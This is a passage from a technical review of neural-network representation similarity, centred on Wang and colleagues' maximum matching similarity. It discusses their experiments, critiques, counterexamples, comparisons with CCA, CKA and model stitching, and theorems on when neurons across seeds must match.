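Wang and colleagues trained VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, and a VGG16 on ImageNet. For each experiment they trained five networks from different seeds, compared the same layer in all ten pairs, and averaged s(ε), the share of neurons in the maximum match. The scores varied little between pairs, so they don't depend much on the seeds.

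| Network | Convolutional layers (VGG) or blocks (ResNet) in each stage | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 91.10% |
| VGG13 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 92.78% |
| VGG16 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 92.84% |
| ResNet18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 94.24% |
| ResNet34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 95.33% |

The first four stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, and the VGG networks have a fifth stage that also has 512. The entry for VGG11 may be a misprint, because the standard version has two layers in each of its last three stages. Wang and colleagues also tested a ResNet10 but report no accuracy for it or for the VGG16 on ImageNet.

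Wang and colleagues recorded the neurons' outputs after ReLU on the validation images. On CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, a channel at full resolution produces 1,024 values per image, or about ten million for 10,000 images. The researchers drew a random sample of these values, as many as there were images, and calculated s(ε) from it. They did this several times and averaged the results.

With 10,000 values per channel and at most 512 channels, chance matches should not be a problem. All positions count, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the score partly reflects whether channels respond at the same places within an image.

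### Similarity from input to output

Wang and colleagues plot s(ε) for every layer at several tolerances but give no table of values. They describe the similarity as relatively high near the input, very low in most convolutional layers ("almost zero" in deep networks), and sometimes high again near the output. The low similarity surprised them because many researchers expect convolutional layers to learn specific patterns, which different networks should then share.

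They attribute the similarity near the input to the shared images and to the small number of weights in each early filter. A standard first-layer VGG filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. Before ReLU, every first-layer channel in either network is a weighted sum of the same 27 pixel values, plus a constant. The 64 channels in each network will normally span the full 28-dimensional space of such sums, so the two layers would match exactly even if no two filters were alike. ReLU makes the match inexact, but the layers still have much in common. This effect weakens quickly with depth, since a 3 × 3 filter in the second layer has 576 weights and its inputs already differ between the networks.

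Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity near the output to the shared labels. Two accurate networks must produce similar outputs, so they argue that the layers just before the output must be similar too. But a CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs, so two networks with identical outputs need to share only ten linear combinations of their last hidden layer's neurons. If that layer has 512 neurons, most of what its neurons encode could still differ. The explanation is stronger if training makes each of these neurons respond mainly to the image's class, because the labels then constrain the individual neurons too.

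The VGG16 networks trained on ImageNet showed no similarity near the output. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the networks' relatively low accuracy, which they say leaves the outputs less well aligned. In support, they note that a trained and an untrained network, which differ greatly in accuracy, also have little similarity near the output. But these two networks differ in much more than accuracy, and ImageNet has more classes (1,000) and larger images than CIFAR-10. Comparing ImageNet networks at several levels of accuracy would be a better test.

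### Sizes of simple matches

The sizes of simple matches, which are matches that are not unions of smaller ones, show whether the matching neurons correspond individually or only in groups. Wang and colleagues plot the distribution of these sizes for one layer near the input and one near the output. The plot labels give the tolerance and the number of neurons from one network in the maximum match.

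| Layer | ε | Minimum R² | Neurons in the maximum match | Range of sizes on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the input | 0.300 | 0.91 | 44 | 0–40 |
| Near the output | 0.152 | 0.98 | 118 | 85–110 |

Wang and colleagues found few small simple matches in either layer. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns a similar representation in both networks, even near the input or output.

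The plots don't identify the networks or the layers. If the early layer has 64 channels, its 44 matching neurons are 69% of the layer. If the late layer has 512, its 118 matching neurons are only 23%. That is a modest share for a layer that Wang and colleagues call similar overall, though the tolerance used for the late layer is also much stricter.

The sizes of the simple matches near the output are hard to explain by class labels alone. If every neuron gave the same response to all images of a class, then with ten classes the activation vectors would lie in a ten-dimensional space, and no simple match would need more than ten neurons from each network. The late layer presumably comes from a CIFAR-10 network, which has ten classes, because the ImageNet networks didn't match near the output. But its simple matches are far larger than ten neurons. Either the networks also share some of the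 variation within classes, or it takes many neurons to average out the variation they don't share.

### How the sampling affects the sizes

Wang and colleagues estimated these sizes by running the randomized search described earlier several times from each neuron and discarding duplicates. This procedure can make small matches look rarer than they are, because it counts distinct matches instead of neurons. Suppose 74 neurons in each network match. Ten of them form exact one-to-one pairs, and the other 64 form a block like the earlier construction, with about 10¹⁸ simple matches of 32 neurons from each network. Five rounds from each of the block's 128 neurons would probably find 640 different large matches, while five rounds from each of the 20 paired neurons would find only ten distinct small ones. Small matches would then make up 10 of the 650 found, or 1.5%, although 14% of the matching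 neurons have an exact partner.

Reporting the smallest match found for each neuron would avoid this. Near the output, the plot shows no match smaller than about 85, so small matches must be rare among those the search found there. Near the input, where the range of sizes starts at zero, the share of neurons with a small match could be noticeably larger than it appears in the plot.

### Pictures of the small matches

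Wang and colleagues found a few small simple matches in fully connected layers. They illustrated one match from each of two such layers, fc1 and fc2, in a randomly chosen pair of networks. For each neuron in a match, they showed the nine images that activate it most strongly, with the two networks' neurons on opposite sides.

The pictures let readers check by eye whether the matching neurons respond to similar things, and one reviewer found them compelling. However, two examples can't show how common such matches are, and nine images show only a neuron's strongest responses. In layers this close to the output, two neurons may also respond strongly to similar images only because both respond to the same class.

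### Untrained networks and stages of training

Two untrained networks also match "to some extent", so a match doesn't always mean the networks have learned the same thing. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because both networks' many starting weights come from the same distribution. This is plausible for very wide layers, where two large random samples could span similar spaces.

Another possible reason is that the measure doesn't subtract each neuron's mean. If each neuron in an untrained layer responds at nearly the same level to every input, the neurons' activation vectors all lie close to the constant vector, and they match without sharing any information about the images. Centring the activations would show how much this contributes.

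Wang and colleagues also compared a network with itself at different stages of training. The trained network was much less similar to its own untrained state than two untrained networks were to each other. Training therefore moves a network's neurons well away from the spans they started with.

These comparisons are useful, but they can't replace a rotated-basis baseline, because an untrained network has different geometry from a trained one. Wang and colleagues did not measure s(ε) or the sizes of simple matches after rotating the basis, so it is unclear how much either result depends on the real neurons.

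### What the reviewers questioned

Wang and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS in 2018. The three reviewers praised the theory but wanted stronger experiments. Two noted that the experiments covered only VGG networks on CIFAR-10, though the published paper also includes ResNets and ImageNet. One suggested comparing a network with a copy adapted to a similar task, where researchers would expect many features to survive. All three ultimately recommended acceptance, two after raising their assessments in response to the authors' reply.

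The third reviewer asked why the middle layers match so poorly and how large a maximum match must be before two layers count as similar. The reviewer also objected to calling the lower layers dissimilar just because they reached high similarity only at ε = 0.5. That tolerance still requires an R² of at least 0.75, which many researchers would consider a good prediction. The reviewer proposed comparing trained networks with untrained ones to test whether chance could produce such matches.

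The same reviewer raised the possibility of fully distributed representations, in which two layers share a linear combination of all their neurons but no subsets match. For example, suppose e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. One layer has neurons e₁ and e₂, and the other has e₁ + e₂ + e₃ and e₃. Both layers can produce e₁ + e₂, the first by adding its neurons and the second by subtracting e₃ from its other neuron. But the four neurons' relative errors are 0.71, 0.71, 0.58 and 1, so at ε = 0.5 the algorithm deletes them all and s is zero.

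### Replications and later use

The only replication seems to be a 2019 course project by Akhila Ranga, Debarati Sarkar and two fellow students at the University of Virginia. They trained two VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them on 500 samples. They report an average simple-match similarity of 3.19% in the last layer and conclude that this agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding.

The low figure is weak evidence of low local similarity. If it is the average share of neurons in a simple match, a low value means that the matches are small, which would suggest more local similarity. It could also be low because many neurons have no match at all. The sample is too small as well. VGG16's widest convolutional layers have 512 channels, so with only 500 values per channel, even unrelated layers could match perfectly.

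Other researchers have discussed the result without repeating the measurement. Johnson uses a small network with hand-chosen weights to criticize the measure, and Kornblith and colleagues cite the low similarity before proposing a different measure.

Neuroscientists use networks trained for object recognition to model the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects, so Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) asked in *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* whether this training leads to a unique representation. They trained pairs of convolutional networks from different starting weights and used the whole second-to-last layer of one to predict the same layer of the other.

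| Dataset | Network designs | Average variance explained | Equivalent relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 63.4–87.5% | 0.60–0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 53.6–65.9% | 0.68–0.58 |

A neuron that the other layer predicts only this well would not match at ε = 0.3, even with every neuron in that layer available. These results are compatible with sizeable matches near the output, because some neurons are more predictable than average and Wang and colleagues' measure also gives credit for predicting a neuron's mean. They also show that a network can be largely predictable from another without meeting a strict tolerance.

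Wang and colleagues' algorithm can delete even neurons that the other layer as a whole predicts well. The small maximum matches it finds therefore don't rule out a linear map that approximates most of the neurons well, though Dong and colleagues conclude that they do.

Later benchmarks have not filled the gap. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 network designs, including vision transformers and language models. It included two forms of Li and colleagues' correlation matching but not maximum matching similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues had described in their 2023 survey.

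No published work appears to measure s(ε) in a transformer. Wang and colleagues tested convolutional image classifiers and always compared the same layer of two networks with the same design. Their code is public, so researchers could extend the experiments to transformers or to comparisons between layers at different depths.

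## Whether a small matching subset means a different representation

Wang and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that the small matches could mean either that the networks learn completely different representations or that subspace matching is a poor way to measure similarity. One of the paper's reviewers had raised the possibility that two layers could do the same job without any match between them. Such layers are easy to construct, which supports the second reading.

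### Equal outputs without a match

Suppose two layers of two neurons each have these activation vectors over three inputs:

- X: x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (0, 2, 3)
- Y: y₁ = (0, 2, 0) and y₂ = (1, 0, 3)

In both layers the vectors add up to (1, 2, 3), so an output neuron that adds its inputs responds identically in the two networks. Yet the maximum match at ε = 0.5 is empty. The elimination algorithm first deletes x₁, which Y predicts with a relative error of 0.95, and keeps x₂, whose error is 0.26. But x₂ alone represents y₁ and y₂ with errors of 0.83 and 0.61, so the algorithm deletes both, which leaves nothing in Y to represent x₂. The match is also empty at every lower tolerance.

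The two neurons in each layer span a plane, and the two planes meet in the line through (1, 2, 3). The output depends only on this line, but none of the four neurons lies on it.

ReLU neurons can produce these vectors. Let each input have three non-negative entries a₁, a₂ and a₃. The first network's neurons compute ReLU(a₁) and ReLU(2a₂ + 3a₃), and the second's compute ReLU(2a₂) and ReLU(a₁ + 3a₃). Both networks output a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ on every input. The vectors above come from the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Repeating each input a thousand times wouldn't change any of the relative errors, so the small number of inputs doesn't explain the missing match.

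In wide layers, two networks can have equal outputs while their neurons match even less closely. Suppose two layers each have 512 perpendicular neurons of equal length, and their spans share only the ten directions needed for ten outputs and are otherwise perpendicular. The neurons' average R² is then 10/512, or 2%. If every neuron has the same R², each has a relative error of 0.99. For all the neurons to match at ε = 0.5, the layers would have to share at least 384 directions.

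However, equal outputs don't make X and Y the same representation. A later neuron in the first network can respond to the first input alone by copying x₁, but no linear combination of Y's neurons comes close to doing this. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. The example therefore shows only that layers without a match can have something important in common.

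### Johnson's objection

Johnson argued in 2019 that the same function can often be computed through different intermediate layers, so two networks can agree perfectly at the output and have no match at a hidden layer. This is correct, and X and Y are an instance of it, but Johnson's own example is faulty.

It uses two small networks without biases. The hidden neurons of the first compute ReLU(a₁) and ReLU(a₂), and those of the second compute ReLU(a₁) and ReLU(−a₂). In both networks, each of two output neurons subtracts the second hidden neuron from the first. The inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The table compares the activation vectors that Johnson states with those computed from the printed weights.

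| | Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 | Each output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, as stated | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| First network, recalculated | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second network, as stated | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second network, recalculated | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

The outputs differ, and the hidden layers partly match. Three of the four hidden neurons have the vector (1, 0), so s is 3/4 at every tolerance. A misprint in the first-layer weights can't explain the discrepancy, because no weights produce the stated vector (1, 1). Without a bias, reversing the sign of an input also reverses the sign of a neuron's weighted sum, so a ReLU neuron can't be positive on both inputs.

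Johnson also argues that we should consider the representations identical because both hidden layers span lines, and any two lines are isomorphic (an invertible linear map carries one onto the other). But with the recalculated vectors, one layer spans a line and the other a plane, so the layers are not isomorphic.

Isomorphism is also far too weak a criterion, because any two spans of equal dimension are isomorphic. Suppose the inputs are four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. A neuron with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) detects cats, and one with (0, 1, 0, 1) detects outdoor scenes. Each vector spans a line, so Johnson's criterion would count them as the same representation. It would also equate any two layers of 512 linearly independent neurons, even if only one of the networks had been trained.

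A useful criterion has to compare the two networks' activations on the same inputs. We could require a single invertible linear map A that takes each input's activations in one network to its activations in the other, so that Y = XA. But then the two layers have equal spans, so s(0) is already 1.

### The threshold and the deletions

X and Y score low partly because of how the algorithm counts. The table compares s(ε) with the share of neurons that pass when we test each one against the whole other layer, without deleting any neurons.

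| ε | Pass against the whole other layer | s(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 0.6, x₂ and y₂ can each be represented within the tolerance by the whole other layer. But Y can't represent x₁, so the algorithm deletes it. This raises the error of y₂ from 0.53 to 0.61, just above the tolerance, so the algorithm deletes y₂ as well, and then x₂. In a wide layer, a single deletion usually matters less, but many deletions together can have the same effect.

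The threshold also discards information. If every neuron in two layers has an R² of 0.74, s(0.5) is zero, the same as for two layers with nothing in common. An average of R² would separate these cases, but it may not show whether individual neurons recur. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the neurons have exact counterparts and the rest are unpredictable, or that every neuron is half predictable. The score s(0.5) would be 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

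Plotting s(ε) for all tolerances from 0 to 1 largely removes the need to choose between a threshold and a graded score. If deleting one neuron never causes another to be deleted, s(ε) is the share of neurons whose relative error is at most ε, and the area above the curve is the average relative error.

### Too few inputs

Too few inputs can raise the score, because two layers match trivially when both span the whole space of activation vectors. If only X spans it, X can represent every neuron in Y, but Y may not be able to represent X's neurons. Deleting the neurons that the other layer can't represent can then still empty both layers.

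Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about similarity measures that are invariant to invertible linear maps has a short proof. Let X and Y be activation matrices with d inputs as rows and n neurons as columns, where n is at least d and both matrices have rank d. Adding n − d suitable rows to each gives square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. An invariant measure therefore gives X and Y the same score as Y compared with itself. The theorem doesn't cover the maximum matching similarity, which depends on the axes, but trivial matches have the same effect on it.

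This limit can matter in practice. If every position in a convolutional layer counts as a separate neuron, a layer with 64 channels on 32 × 32 images has 65,536 neurons, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a measure could require more examples than training did.

With more inputs than neurons, the inflation shrinks but doesn't disappear. The earlier factor of √(1 − n/d) for unrelated layers also applies to partly predictable neurons, so their measured relative error is roughly the true error times this factor. The table shows the effect on a neuron with a true error of 0.7.

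| Inputs per neuron | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured relative error | 0 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

With two inputs per neuron, this neuron would wrongly pass at ε = 0.5. Wang and colleagues had about 20 inputs per neuron in their widest CIFAR-10 layers, and correcting for the small remaining inflation would only lower their scores. A simple safeguard is to fit the linear combinations on half the inputs and measure the errors on the other half.

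### What CCA and CKA report

Researchers more often compare layers with measures that don't involve individual neurons. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combination of neurons in each layer whose activations correlate best, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues recommend, compares the similarities between inputs in one layer with those in the other. If we subtract each neuron's mean, the linear version is

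CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The two small layers X and Y are considerably similar by these measures. Suppose the neurons are silent on many other inputs, so their means are close to zero.

| Measure | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|
| Maximum matching similarity at ε = 0.5 | 0 |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | 0.52 |
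| Linear CKA | 0.70 |
| R² for predicting Y from X | 0.60 |
| R² for predicting X from Y | 0.87 |

CCA finds a correlation of 1 along the shared line and 0.18 in the remaining direction. (If we used only the three original inputs, subtracting the means would leave two dimensions, both layers would span them, and CCA would give a perfect score for the trivial reason described above.)

Kornblith and colleagues explain that CKA and CCA both add up the squared overlaps between the layers' directions of variation, but CCA counts all directions equally, while CKA weights each overlap by the variance along the two directions. For example, suppose two layers of 100 neurons share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has 99 other directions with a variance of 1 that don't overlap with the other layer's. CKA is then 0.99 and CCA is 0.01. If every neuron mixes all its layer's directions equally,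 the shared direction explains half of each neuron's variance. That leaves a relative error of 0.71, so s(0.5) is zero.

Two layers can therefore have high CKA and a very small maximum match, and some evidence suggests that trained networks resemble this example. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and found that the layers mainly share their directions of largest variance, which are far fewer than the neurons. The last hidden layer has 64 neurons, but the networks share about ten dimensions there, the same as the number of classes.

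CKA can also be low when every neuron has an exact counterpart. Suppose two layers contain the same two uncorrelated neurons, but the first neuron is ten times as active as the second in one layer and a tenth as active in the other. Then s(0) is 1, but CKA is 0.02. Yamins and Nayebi prove more generally that an exact linear equivalence between two layers does not guarantee a high CKA.

The meaning of a high CKA also depends on the inputs. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a winning entry in the ICLR 2026 Re-Align Challenge, argues that when the images cover many categories, CKA mostly measures whether the models separate the categories. Among the vision models it compares, those with the least capacity align best, and restricting the images to dog breeds reveals disagreements that are not visible with the full set. But Kornblith and colleagues calculated CKA within single CIFAR-10 classes and got values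 similar to those for all images. They compared networks of the same design, whereas the challenge entry compared different designs, which may explain why only the entry found much disagreement within categories.

CKA also needs many inputs. For two unrelated layers of n random neurons and d inputs, linear CKA is roughly n/(n + d). With 512 neurons, this is 0.5 for 512 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a correction that removes this inflation from the terms of the formula. The correction can't be perfect because no estimator of CKA is unbiased, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They propose a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

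### What stitching reports

Csiszárik and colleagues judged their linear maps by model stitching, which uses a map to join the first part of one network (the sender) to the last part of another (the receiver). For X and Y, the map can put x₁ + x₂ in the position of y₁ and zero in the position of y₂, and the receiver's output is then exactly right.

The stitched layer in this case is (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 0), which is very different from Y. Something similar seems to happen in trained networks when researchers choose the map that gives the best accuracy. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small ResNets at layers far apart and still reached high accuracy when the sender's layer came later in its network than the receiver's. They suspected that the map was producing activations different from those the receiver normally gets, which happened to yield similar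 results.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this kind of stitching with a basic check that every layer should be most similar to itself. Stitching trained for accuracy passed for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 networks and 24% in small vision transformers, even though training started from a map that always passes. They argue that the training improves accuracy by moving the activations outside the range the receiver normally produces.

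Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that use entirely different information. Their receiver recognized handwritten digits in greyscale images with 99.0% accuracy, while their sender had learned to distinguish plain patches of colour. After they trained the map between the networks on coloured patches, the combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, whichever layer they joined. They also replaced the sender of another digit network with random noise arranged in ten clusters, and stitching still succeeded. The map only has to send each cluster to activations that the receiver assigns to a separate class for each cluster, so we can learn little from the result about what the clusters represent.

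*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes such failures to testing in only one direction. Stitching tests whether the receiver can use the sender's activations, but not whether the two networks treat the same inputs as equivalent. Successful stitching therefore can't show that two layers represent the same things, even when the maximum match is empty.

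### Recognizing the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of similarity measures with a known answer. If two networks have the same design but were trained from different seeds, a good measure should rate each layer in one as most similar to the corresponding layer in the other. The table combines their results for a ten-layer convolutional network with those of Balogh and Jelasity, all on CIFAR-10. PWCCA is a version of CCA that weights directions by how much of a layer's activity they account for. Direct matching chooses the map that best reproduces the receiver's normal activations.

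| Measure | Ten-layer network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | – | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Stitching, map trained for accuracy | – | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | – | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by error | – | 92.5% | 25.2% |

Random guessing would pick the right block 12.5% of the time in ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time in the transformer, which has twelve. PWCCA matches those rates exactly. CKA is clearly best here, but not everywhere. When Kornblith and colleagues compared activations after each sublayer's residual connection in translation transformers, CCA identified 95.2% of the sublayers correctly and linear CKA only 73.6%.

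A measure does well on this test if it ranks the right layer first, however low the similarity it assigns. If s(0.5) were 3% for corresponding layers and zero for all others, it would get a perfect score. Neither group included the maximum matching similarity, so CKA's success in the test is not evidence that the low values of s(ε) are wrong.

Broader benchmarks don't produce an overall winner either. In *ReSi*, Klabunde and colleagues tested measures on tasks such as distinguishing networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones, or putting a network's layers in the right order. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs. For a ResNet18, Li and colleagues' one-to-one matching was good at separating networks that rely on different shortcuts in their training data (0.97 out of 1), but its scores had almost no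 correlation with the distance between layers (0.01, compared with 0.87 for CKA). For the language model BERT, the matching's correlation with layer distance was 0.99. These tests define similarity by a network's training, its predictions or the depth of its layers. None of them contains a known set of matching neurons, so they can't show whether a low s(ε) correctly describes two layers.

### What a low score establishes

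The maximum match contains every other match, so a neuron outside it belongs to no match of any size. Two neurons form a match at ε = 0.5 if the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors is at least 0.87. If s(0.5) is 5%, then at most 5% of the neurons in the two layers can have such a counterpart or belong to groups of neurons that represent each other within the tolerance. This limit holds regardless of the order in which the algorithm deletes neurons. The one exception is neurons that differ mainly by a constant, which may count as unmatched even if they correlate well.

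We can infer much less about the layers as wholes from a low score. Any value below 1 guarantees only that at least one neuron can't be predicted within the tolerance from the entire other layer. The other unmatched neurons may have failed because of earlier deletions. The score also doesn't limit what the layers can produce by combining neurons, as the shared line in X and Y shows.

Wang and colleagues' first reading, that the networks learn completely different representations, therefore doesn't follow from their measurements. The second reading is right if the aim is to measure all the information two layers share. But subspace matching is directly relevant to someone who has explained individual neurons in one network and hopes to find them in another. The near-zero scores in deep convolutional layers mean that very few neurons in those layers have a close counterpart, even if the two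 networks give identical outputs.

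## Why neurons line up or fail to

Khosla and Williams found that neurons match across seeds better than randomly rotated axes do. The nonlinearity probably explains this. Yet in deep layers, few neurons have a close counterpart in another network. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

### Where a ReLU neuron bends

A ReLU neuron's output bends where its weighted sum crosses zero. If two neurons have weighted sums z₁ and z₂, any linear combination a·ReLU(z₁) + b·ReLU(z₂) can bend only along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. ReLU(z₁ + z₂) bends along the diagonal z₁ + z₂ = 0, so no such combination can equal it. For example, matching it at (z₁, z₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires a = b = 1, but at (1, −1) the combination then gives 1, while ReLU(z₁ + z₂) gives 0.

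Rotating a layer before ReLU therefore changes what the next layer can compute. Suppose a second network has the same two sums rotated by 45°, u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The table gives the relative error when we predict each neuron in the second network from both neurons in the first.

| Neuron | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
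| u | 0 | 0.37 |
| v | 0 | 0.62 |

The errors are the same in the other direction. At ε = 0.5, the maximum match contains all four neurons before ReLU but is empty after it. This is because deleting the worse-predicted neuron in one network leaves a single neuron, which cannot represent either neuron in the other network within that error.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear maps applied before a nonlinearity are equivalent to some invertible linear map applied after it. For ReLU, the only such maps are those that reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped nonlinearity, only reorderings qualify. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible linear map qualifies.

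They tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weighted sums of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. In another experiment, they counted the units in a ResNet-50 that respond to a recognizable visual concept. Rotation reduced the count in the standard network, but not in a version without ReLU at the output of its residual blocks.

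These experiments show that a trained network depends on its axes, but they don't show that another network will put the same features on them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a layer's basis privileged if something in the design, such as ReLU, makes its axes special, and notes that features often don't line up with those axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also concludes that the basis matters, but that networks can reach the same accuracy with different bases.

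### When linear equivalence forces neurons to match

Yamins and Nayebi give conditions under which two networks must have the same neurons. They call two networks weakly equivalent at a layer if an affine map that loses no information converts one network's weighted sums into the other's on every input. A neuron is "used" if its weighted sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.

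Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly equivalent at two adjacent layers. If no two used neurons in a layer bend in the same place, every used neuron in the first of those layers has its own counterpart in the other network, with the same weighted sum up to scale. The proof for ReLU has four steps:

1. Write the next layer's sums as a function of this layer's sums. This function bends exactly where the sum of some used neuron is zero.
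2. An affine map cannot create a bend, and one that loses no information cannot remove one. The two networks must therefore bend in the same places, once the map has put them in common coordinates.
3. Take a piece of the boundary where only neuron j of the first network bends. The second network has finitely many neurons, so one of them must bend along some part of that piece.
4. Two affine functions that are zero on the same flat boundary are multiples of each other, so this neuron's sum is a multiple of neuron j's.

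In the 45° example, the networks are weakly equivalent before ReLU, but their neurons don't match. By the theorem, they cannot also be weakly equivalent at the next layer if that layer uses all their neurons.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of neurons that match. Suppose a network of this design must use at least m of the layer's d neurons to reach a given loss on the task. Then at least m/d of the layer's neurons match. For example, if the network needs 300 of a layer's 512 neurons, at least 300/512, or about 59%, must match.

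Correlation can miss a match of this kind, because the theorem allows a negative scale for ReLU. The neurons ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) both bend at t = 0 but never respond to the same input. For softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth approximation of ReLU, the scale must be 1.

Real networks are never exactly equivalent, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the typical errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and W the second network's weights between them. The share of neurons that match to a chosen accuracy is at least

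m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d),

where κ depends on the chosen accuracy and on the set of networks considered. As the errors shrink to zero, the guaranteed share rises to m/d. But Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate κ for any real design, so nobody can yet tell how small the errors must be before the bound guarantees anything.

### Carrying the match back from the output

The first theorem assumes that the networks are already equivalent at two layers. The second assumes equivalence only at the last layer and works backwards. If the next-to-last layers differed, the nonlinearity would normally make the last layers differ too, so the neurons in the next-to-last layers must match. The same argument then applies one layer earlier, and so on, a process Yamins and Nayebi call zippering.

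It requires every layer to be minimal, which roughly means that its neurons compute distinguishable functions and none is redundant. The earlier pair of small networks that both output a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ without any match is not a counterexample, because their inputs are never negative, so no neuron's sum crosses zero and ReLU has no effect.

Even minimal networks can violate the conclusion, but only for exceptional weights that have zero volume in the space of all weights, so random draws would almost never produce them. Training does not draw weights at random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptional ones.

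The approximate version shows how quickly the guarantee can weaken. If the last layers differ by e, and a mismatch can grow by a factor of up to L for each layer we go back, then k layers earlier the share of neurons that match with accuracy θ is at least

1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d),

provided that e is small enough. With e = 0.5, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and 512 neurons per layer, the guaranteed share is 80% one layer back and 22% two layers back. Three layers back, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. These values are only illustrative, since L has not been estimated for trained networks either.

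### Which assumption fails

Yamins and Nayebi report no new experiments and rely partly on a 2025 study by Thobani and colleagues, who compared AlexNet-like networks from different seeds. Before each nonlinearity, a layer in one network was quite close to a linear map of the same layer in the other. The fit was much worse after the nonlinearity, but it recovered at the next layer's weighted sums.

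The worse fit after the nonlinearity is better read as evidence that many neurons do not match, as in the 45° example. Yamins and Nayebi read it as a sign that the networks use their neurons, since they think a perfect fit there would make the nonlinearity irrelevant. But if every neuron had a counterpart with the same sum up to a positive scale, the outputs after ReLU would also fit perfectly, however much the networks used their neurons. The worse fit also suggests that Wang and colleagues' scores are low partly because they recorded neurons after ReLU. Measuring s(ε) before and after the nonlinearity would show how much this matters.

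Where matching subsets are small, the theorems' assumptions could be failing in several ways. First, the layers may be too far from linear equivalence. The linear predictions Dong and colleagues made between trained networks left between 12% and 46% of the variance unexplained. Without a value for κ, we cannot tell whether the theorems guarantee any matches with errors of this size.

Second, the task may require only a small part of a wide layer. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had up to 512 channels per layer but only ten classes to distinguish. If 50 channels are enough in a 512-channel layer, the guaranteed share is under 10% even with exact equivalence. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, because larger models keep improving with more data and computation. This evidence is indirect because a neuron can lower the loss slightly without being necessary to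 reach a given loss. They suggest measuring m/d by pruning neurons or retraining with narrower layers.

The hardness assumption has some experimental support. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks develop more similar dynamics across seeds, even though their weights become more different. But similar dynamics do not require matching neurons.

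Finally, the networks may contain redundant neurons, which zippering excludes but training does not. Two networks may also cover the same subspace with different numbers of filters.

Godfrey and colleagues tested reordering and rescaling more directly by stitching together pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with a map that could only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors. Across 32 pairs of networks with about 91% accuracy, this lowered accuracy by less than roughly ten percentage points at most layers, and an unrestricted linear map lowered it less. The researchers conclude that neurons from different seeds are not simply reordered copies of each other. They chose the maps for accuracy, so the earlier caution about stitching also applies.

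### Which parts of a transformer have special axes

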